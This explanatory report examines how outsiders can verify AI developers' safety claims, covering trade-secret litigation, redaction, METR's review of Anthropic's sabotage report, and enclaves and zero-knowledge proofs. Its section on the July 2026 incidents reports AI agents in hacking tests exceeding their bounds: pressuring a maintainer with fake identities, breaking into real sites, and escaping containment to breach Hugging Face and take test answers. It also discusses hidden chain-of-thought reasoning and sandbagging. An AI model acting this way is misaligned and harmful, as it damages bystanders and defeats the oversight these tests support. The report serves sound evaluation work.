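To decide whether a regulation takes property, courts weigh the economic damage, the character and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the law would leave the property alone. In 2002 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy, even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep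 their ingredients secret. According to a passage of the opinion that xAI quotes, a state must also show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable trade secrets.

A government's early promises of secrecy, or even its early silence, can constrain later lawmakers, because companies that invested under the old rule may be able to block a new one or demand payment. But a government can set new terms for information it has not yet received, as Monsanto's later submissions show, and in AI the secrets protected by the old rule may quickly lose their value.

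The Oregon case suggests that some companies have less protection. The manufacturers argued that every publication under the public-interest exception would be an unconstitutional taking, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected that claim. PhRMA (2026), the industry association that lost, argued to the Supreme Court that under the ruling a drug manufacturer could never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the question for the Court is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the justices asked the federal government for its view in June 2026.

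If heavy regulation weakens the expectation of secrecy, AI developers have a stronger claim to secrecy than drug manufacturers, because few rules have applied to them so far. That claim might also grow stronger each year that lawmakers don't require them to disclose their secrets.

### Redaction in the state laws

Hattingh raised this worry in September 2025 about transparency bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. The bills required developers to publish their safety protocols but let them redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. Developers had to describe and justify their redactions as far as they could without revealing the secrets. The bills set no standard for these justifications and no procedure for challenging them. In every state but California, the attorney general could request the unredacted document but didn't have to, and the bills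 didn't specify what the attorney general could do with it.

Letting companies redact trade secrets creates two problems. A company might falsely claim trade secrecy to hide something merely embarrassing. It might also redact a real trade secret that the public needs to know to understand a catastrophic risk, and catching false claims of trade secrecy would not prevent that.

Hattingh proposed a remedy for each. Developers would submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the developer a hearing. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims and let the public petition it to do so. Developers also could not redact information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still withhold it on other grounds, such as national security. Hattingh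 wanted this exception in the law from the start, so that no developer could later claim to have relied on complete protection.

Hattingh wrote in January 2026 that two enacted laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, explicitly exempt trade secrets from disclosure. The exemptions haven't removed the companies' doubts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) lists trade secret protection among the tricky questions that SB 53 raised for them.

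Illinois also lets companies redact trade secrets, but a company's independent auditor can read the full text and could notice if a redacted passage contained nothing valuable. When the Illinois requirement was still a bill, Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous claims. That doubt still seems fair, since the developer hires the auditor and deciding what counts as a trade secret is a lawyer's job.

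The more a law lets companies redact from what they publish, the more important it is that an independent auditor has read the full text. But an audit can only partly replace publication. Hattingh compares undisclosed training data to an ingredient that scientists recognise as toxic only after its manufacturer has listed it. If the text is published, thousands of readers may find a problem that nobody had thought to look for, whereas an auditor checks for known ones.

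### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 gives trade secrets no such protection. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI models released in 2022 or later to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics that include the data's sources, its size and how they cleaned it. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and the next day posted a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

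xAI argued that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire whatever they were missing. It had begun its work in early 2023, before the bill existed, and expected the law to protect its secrets. The company also said that consumers would learn more from reports by developers or outside certifiers who test how well a model performs. xAI was attacking one disclosure law, and was hardly volunteering for a safety audit, but its argument treats outside testing as a better alternative to publication.

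xAI's boldest claim was that forced disclosure resembles an outright seizure of land, because the owner of a secret loses the right to exclude others from it. If courts accepted this, a developer might try to extend the argument to compulsory audits, since it would rather exclude auditors too. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won a trade-secret case on this theory. He also thought xAI's expectation of secrecy was weak, because AI regulation was just beginning when the company started and California already made firms disclose the chemicals in products from cookware to pesticides.

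On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It argued that the differences matter, but never alleged that its own datasets were unique or significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. However, Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote the judge as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets".

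To make a stronger case, xAI will have to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from what everyone in the field knows. It can do this without publishing them, because courts can take such evidence under seal. An auditor could ask a developer for the same precision in private, and a developer that can't say which secret an audit would expose has given little reason to refuse one.

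xAI appealed. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, California told the Ninth Circuit that xAI had not named any particular trade secret that the law would make it publish. In its reply brief, xAI argued that competitors could work out which data to gather from even an incomplete list of its sources. A brief supporting the state, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, stressed that the law doesn't ask for the datasets themselves, proprietary algorithms or source code. But the statute doesn't say how detailed a high-level summary must be, and at the hearing on November 18 Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

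The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still have to post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the ruling may leave the takings claim unresolved.

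## The objection that verification endangers the public

Developers also warn that verification could harm the public, whereas a leaked trade secret mostly hurts the company that owned it. They may mean either of two risks. Evidence that a model is safe can contain hazardous information, such as a method for making a weapon. Outside testing can also cause harm directly, because a tester has to run the model, and the model may do damage. These claims need different answers, since limiting who may read a document won't stop a model from breaking into a website.

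### Hazardous information in safety evidence

Suppose a developer wants to show that its AI can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its staff write a threat model, an account of how an attacker would proceed and where the AI's help would matter most. They question the AI about the hardest steps, have experts mark the answers, and note any wording that got past the filters. If the developer published all this, an attacker would learn which steps are hardest, which answers are correct and how to get them from the AI.

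Much of what the public needs to know is far less dangerous:

| Part of the evidence | Danger if published | What the developer could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threat model | Guides an attacker through the difficult steps | The kind of attacker it tested for |
| Unrepaired weakness in a safeguard | Anyone can exploit it until the developer repairs it | How many weaknesses testers found, and how many remain |
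| Details of the company's security | Helps a thief plan a break-in | The security standard it meets, and who checked |
| Whether a test took place, who ran it, for how long, and the overall result | Usually little | The information itself |

Even an overall result can be harmful, because a criminal who reads that a model on sale gives real help with weapons knows which model to choose. But customers and regulators need that finding more than any other, and the developer can publish it without the model's answers.

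Some hazardous information also becomes safer with time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but did not name the software until a week later. Such a flaw loses most of its danger once everyone has installed the fix, whereas a good biological threat model may stay dangerous for decades. A developer could therefore promise to publish the weaknesses in its filters after fixing them, and keep its biological threat models secret.

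The argument for withholding information is strong when it applies to publication. A developer can't recall a published document, and a single malicious reader could do more harm than thousands of honest readers do good. Cutting the obviously dangerous sentences may not be enough. If a report lists the topics a filter covers and its score on each, an attacker can work out where the filter is weakest, even though no single line reveals it.

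A trusted reader could still inspect the full text confidentially, compare it with the published version, and state publicly whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

The risk of a leak by an outside reader matters more for information about a pathogen than for a trade secret, because the people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk. This is a good reason to choose readers who already handle such material securely, but a weaker reason to have no outside reader, especially for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already shown two government institutes the known weaknesses in their safeguards.

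### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic tried this arrangement in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to comment publicly on the report's argument and its redactions.

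METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what its staff saw. From August 20 they had both the full draft of the risk report and the version with Anthropic's planned cuts. They received an unredacted internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions, such as whether it had trained the model to conceal an ability, and let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

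The public did not see the checklist answers. The cuts in the report itself covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had got. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be confident that nothing was missing elsewhere.

METR called the redactions relatively small. It agreed that they fitted Anthropic's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and that they reasonably balanced those concerns against the public's interest in transparency. METR thought that publishing each redacted passage would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made things worse.

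The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions covered how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, and some details of how the two newer models differed. Anthropic kept the estimate and the details secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

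The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. If a developer rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave incriminating reasoning out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR still thought that Anthropic was overconfident about catching hidden reasoning, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

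METR depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. To check the accuracy of the company's checklist answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, although it made no changes.

The case is less informative about the most dangerous material. Anthropic's report did not cover biological weapons, and METR's main comment on the redacted details was that they would plausibly benefit competitors. METR could judge those redactions because its staff understand how companies train models. Judging redactions to a biological threat model would require a biologist, and probably stricter rules for handling the document.

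Anthropic repeated the practice with its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, giving METR an unredacted version (METR, 2026). METR's staff could therefore draw on five passages that the public version omits when they wrote the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with several companies that had looser terms. Participants could withdraw without a public announcement, and could redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers could not tell where most of the gaps were. A trusted reader is much more useful when the developer has to mark every cut, as Anthropic did.

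### The incidents of July 2026

The claim that testing itself does harm is better supported. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of outside tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular.

AISI set AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. It gave them access to the real internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

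In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a real maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI's model reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public, and briefly exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the set-up did not work. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

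AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds.

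Irregular's tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but its staff had left internet access on by mistake. They had also invented a company for the models to attack, without realising that its name matched a real web address. An OpenAI model then broke into the real website as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models from several of its customers attacked the same site, and that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That rate is low, but Irregular runs thousands of simulations before each release. At a hypothetical rate of 1 in 20,000, a tester that ran 100,000 simulations could expect about five incidents.

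The victims of a break-in by an AI model may not notice it. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems from a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three, and neither had detected the activity.

A more damaging incident that July involved no outside tester. OpenAI was measuring its own models' hacking ability, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and turned off the usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an intermediary program. According to OpenAI, the models found an unknown flaw in that program, moved through the company's research systems to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's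 security team detected and stopped the activity on its own servers.

| | AISI | Irregular | OpenAI's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | A government institute | A private testing company | The developer |
| Internet access | On, by design | On, by mistake | Off, until the models found a way out |
| Safeguards against hacking | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered |
| Outcome | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no real-world harm found | Models broke into a real website | Models broke into Hugging Face and took the test answers |

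### Whether the danger comes from outsiders

All three tests gave a capable model a hacking task with its safeguards lowered, and only two involved outsiders. Three cases with different models and tasks can't establish who tests more safely, but the Hugging Face break-in in July shows that such tests can be dangerous even when the developer runs them. OpenAI ran that test itself, so turning away every outside evaluator would not have prevented the break-in.

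Refusing outside testers would reduce the danger only if their tests were run in addition to the developer's own or were less well contained. Both are partly true. Each additional organisation means more runs and another test environment that someone could set up wrongly. Anthropic spent months strengthening its security in 2026 and later concluded that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. AISI and Irregular both made mistakes that a more careful tester could have avoided.

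Developers are partly responsible for these conditions. Irregular usually has to complete its evaluations within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check whether an environment is sealed or whether an invented name belongs to someone. A developer could give testers access earlier. It could also host the tests itself, as with evaluators who need a model's internals, but OpenAI's experience suggests hosting would not be enough for the most capable models.

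Testers cannot simply leave the safeguards on, because a thief who stole the weights could remove them, and the test may miss what the model could then do. Testing a model without internet access may also understate the danger. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts think sealing models off makes it harder to understand their true capabilities. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, is among those who favour controlled access to realistic online environments for certain models. A sealed test is safer for bystanders, but a sufficiently capable model might escape from it anyway.

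Outside scrutiny also led a developer to find harm it had missed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own models' hacking tests and found three break-ins. The search overlooked transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found later only because it was collecting material to share with METR.

The objection therefore applies only to tests in which an outsider lets a capable model act with its safeguards lowered. For those tests, it is a serious reason to require good containment from everyone who runs them, including developers. It does not apply to an auditor who reads safety documents and interviews staff, as in the Illinois audit, or to METR's review of the sabotage report.

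### What changed for outside testers

OpenAI said on August 4 that it would review its approach to third-party testing over the following weeks. The review would cover how it identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI would also set expectations for isolation, monitoring, credential handling and when to stop a test, and clarify how testers should report incidents. It did not announce new rules on these subjects, and it said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation.

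Anthropic at first went further and paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models. By August 31 it had resumed them under a list of required practices. By default, tests must run without internet access in an environment that the tester verifies beforehand. The tester must confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model exactly what is out of bounds, and use live monitoring that can end a run. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, as one would expect if it thinks the danger comes from the tests rather than from who runs them.

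AISI paused its own highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that most evaluations could resume, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. Other evaluators still had problems. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three incidents in October in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving another outside tester, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

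AISI did lose access to some new models that autumn. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision in early September as the first time the institute had been left out of testing before one of the company's releases. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation that these were American companies and that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This differs from the explanation the timing might suggest, which is a reaction to the summer's incidents.

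The restriction seems to have been brief. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of October 11 that the administration had withdrawn its request. That month, METR's evaluators received their employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. Outside testers now work under stricter conditions than they did in July, but the only clear loss of access happened because a government wanted to test the models first.

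## Whether a claim can be checked without revealing what lies behind it

The fears about weights, trade secrets and hazardous information mostly depend on the assumption that an evaluator has to see something sensitive to check a claim. Three technical methods are designed to avoid this. A controlled interface runs the evaluator's program on the developer's servers and returns only limited results. A secure enclave runs the test in a protected part of a chip that neither side can look into. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could use one to show that a particular model gave a particular answer while keeping the model secret.

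### The evaluator's secrets

An evaluator also has secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a safety test, those questions may end up in its next model's training data, which would make that model's score misleading. Questions about weapons or hacking can themselves be hazardous. A developer that knows how the evaluator marks the answers can also raise its score without making the model safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test and controlled their emissions properly only during it. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows about every evaluation and runs the model itself.

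The paper defines a "mutual privacy problem" as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need the model's internal activity, while the developer needs to know that the evaluator's program won't copy the weights. The easiest way for the developer to check is to read the program, which may reveal the test.

The usual arrangement favours the developer because evaluators send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they keep no data, but an evaluator can't check this. OpenAI's o3 was therefore tested on only the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not the fully private set.

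Keeping a test secret from the developer can also make it less effective. After METR tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. An evaluator who wants to keep a test secret therefore needs to know more about the model.

### Running approved programs on the developer's servers

A controlled interface works roughly as follows:

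1. The evaluator writes an analysis as a program, such as one that measures how the model's internal activity changes when a question becomes more dangerous.
2. The developer reads the program and approves or rejects it.
3. The developer's servers run the program next to the weights.
4. A filter limits the size and kind of output, and the evaluator receives a score or a chart.

Limiting the output protects weights well because there are so many of them. A model with 400 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each has 1.6 trillion bits of weights, while a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 7 bits. Even an evaluator who hid a piece of the weights in every score would need more than 200 billion tests to copy the model.

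The same limit protects trade secrets much less, since a single yes or no could reveal whether the developer trained on a certain dataset. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest adding random noise to results so that nobody can infer individual training examples from them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes the results less precise, and it hides individual examples better than it hides general facts about how the developer trains its models.

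Controlled interfaces have two weaknesses for the evaluator. In the best-known proposal, the "flexible query API", the developer must read and approve all the evaluator's code, so the test doesn't stay secret. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer ran the approved program on the right model.

### One claim, from fingerprint to signed result

An enclave can address both weaknesses. Suppose a developer claims that its deployed model scored below 5% on a secret test, where the score is the share of 500 harmful requests that the model helped with. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that could support this claim:

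1. The auditor agrees the questions and the marking program with a regulator. The developer doesn't see them.
2. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key, which others can use to encrypt data, and a private key for decrypting it, which never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software is running and which public key belongs to it. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the software with the published version.
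4. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the weights and another of the test. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
6. The enclave runs the test in a sealed compartment, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest. In this example the model helps with 16 of the 500 requests, and only the score of 3.2% leaves the enclave.
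7. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the two fingerprints to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
8. When the developer deploys the model, a new enclave compares the weights it has received with the fingerprint in the log and stops if they differ. With each reply, it can give the user a signed statement that links the reply to the tested model and its score.

The last step supports the claim that the tested model is the deployed one. Without it, the public would know that some set of weights scored 3.2%, but the developer could be selling access to a different set.

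Both sides still have to trust the company that makes the enclave. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which involve observing a chip's behaviour from outside to infer what it is processing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Anyone faking a result would then have to compromise every enclave, but the weights would be harder to keep secret, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak them.

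### How far enclaves have come

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They tested it with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. The model produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside it on the same number of processor cores, so the enclave reduced speed by about a tenth. It also required a larger machine, which raised the price per token to 2.2 times that of the unprotected processors.

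Most of the expense came from not using an AI chip. A graphics processor (GPU), which usually runs AI models, produced 202 tokens per second. Judging by the prices the paper lists, a token from the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one from the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the comparison between the GPU and ordinary processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't measure it.

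In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect what each side puts into a test, but wrote that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. That doubt now looks less serious because companies have begun to build commercial services this way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing a similar system. These services are meant to keep customers' prompts private, but outside auditors can also use the chips' signed statements to check what ran.

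Enclaves for safety tests are less advanced. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres, but only with small systems that customers don't use. An early demonstration of the idea could only run standard test sets and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. It also required everyone to be online at the same time.

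A protected chip doesn't make the whole service secure, either. Miller describes an experiment in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. Three providers are too few to show that enclaves make leaks more likely, but the case suggests that enclaves don't always prevent them.

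### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. A developer could prove that its model gave a certain reply in five steps:

1. It converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds slightly differently on different machines, and a proof needs one exact answer.
2. It publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
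3. It runs the model on the prompt and records the intermediate numbers.
4. It fixes those numbers too, and then proves that they satisfy the equations of the model at randomly chosen points. A hash of everything it has already fixed determines the points, so it can't pick convenient ones.
5. The checker verifies the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, and never receives the weights.

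Checking a calculation with random numbers can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If C is wrong and the numbers in r come from a large enough range, the two results will almost never match. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and add ways to hide the tables.

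In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its measured performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. One H100 processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to verify. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which took 39 minutes but is needed only once for about 16 million requests.

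At that speed, one H100 could process a test of 500 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in about 80 minutes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the model's most likely next word. That would suit a multiple-choice test. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but to a looser standard. The 1,024-token limit also rules out tests in which an AI agent works through hundreds of steps.

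Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random word choices and where the model stops. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore useful for checking open models, whose weights are already public.

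| Method | Model and hardware | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 2025 (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed; ordinary cloud processors | 2.2 times the price of the same kind of processors without an enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2026 (Pogorelec) | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active; one H100 | About 72 times ordinary use per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
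| Proof that isn't zero-knowledge, 2026 (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters; one RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the same whole-number model |

These proofs are now much more practical than older figures suggest. zkLLM, a system from 2024, could prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. *Towards Verifiable AI* also presents a much faster method that checks a random sample of the calculation, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, which a developer would want to keep secret.

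An overhead of 72 times is far too high for a company to prove every reply to every customer, but an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a developer secretly answers 1% of requests with a cheaper model. If the auditor picks 300 past replies at random and demands a proof for each, the chance of catching at least one substitute is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The developer must commit to the model and store the replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

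Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. To produce the proof, the developer has to run the model on the test questions, so it sees the questions. Of the three methods, only the enclave can hide both the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer.

### The model in the proof and the model customers use

FlashProve and Sable prove what a whole-number version of a model would answer, but companies normally serve a version that uses ordinary AI arithmetic. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version differed from the usual one on the most likely token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. Even at the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, the two versions would match throughout a 100-token reply only about once in a thousand times, so an auditor who demanded an exact match would accuse honest companies.

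A developer could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers, though this would lower the model's quality somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, but Sable's versions of two newer models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the normal service unchanged. The company records parts of each calculation as the model runs, and later proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within the machine's rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. A company that skips half the work has a 1 in 2^105 chance of passing a check of 105 samples, and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing even once in 2^64 attempts.

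But the guarantee applies only at or above the chosen threshold. With Song's default of one half, a company could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the words, in every reply without failing the check. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is also at an early stage. It took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

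### What a valid result leaves open

The signature in the invented example proves that a model with a certain fingerprint scored 3.2% on a test with another fingerprint. The test may still be bad. The signature would be just as valid if the test's requests were easy to recognise as harmful, or if the model deliberately performed below its ability. Secrecy makes this problem worse because the public can't read the requests, so a regulator or a second expert has to judge them.

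The test must also cover the version that customers use. The protocol can prove that one version was made from another, but the two may behave differently. In the Schnabl prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

These methods also cannot show that a developer uses the same model everywhere. A signed reply identifies only the model that produced it. The company could run another model internally or give one to a particular customer, and neither would appear in the log. The same weights can also behave differently if the company changes the filters, standing instructions or tools. The protocol could include those settings in the fingerprint, but many routine updates would then require a new test.

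For much of an audit, the auditor has to read records and interview people, for example to find out whether managers read a worrying test result before they approved a release, or whether staff felt free to object. An enclave can't establish these things because they aren't calculations.

### The highest assurance levels

These gaps help explain why Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. An AAL-3 auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, and it is hard to prove that something did not happen. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor also has to keep monitoring, since a conclusion can become outdated within days. The information that would most reassure an outsider would often also do the most damage if it leaked.

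Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended pilots of both simple and advanced methods. The simple ones include rewarding whistleblowers and having auditors work inside the company with an employee's access. The advanced ones include recording how a company uses its computing power and installing devices that send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but let nothing in.

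Some of the pieces have since appeared. METR's placement of six evaluators at Anthropic in October resembles the proposal for auditors inside the company, although their employee-like access doesn't include an AAL-3 auditor's authority to examine any system or decision. *AViD Workshop 2026* records that participants thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running, and Anthropic published FlashProve later that year. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards proofs of how a company trained a model, which could help an auditor rule out secret training runs. Its method took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 13-billion-parameter model, but on a sample of only 512 tokens, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions.

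None of this amounts to an AAL-3 audit, so the January judgement still holds. AAL-4 is further away because it assumes that the company, and perhaps its government, is trying to cheat. An enclave's signature is then only as reliable as the supply chain that produced the chip. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking an international agreement to pause AI training are not ready to deploy.

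### Which fears of leakage the methods answer

Controlled interfaces already address the concern about stolen weights for tests with small, predictable outputs. They require staff to build the interface and review the evaluators' programs, but no new cryptography. A developer that rejects such a test over the risk of theft would have to explain how anyone could copy the model from a list of scores. Enclaves can also keep the test questions secret, but so far developers and evaluators have publicly demonstrated this only with small models.

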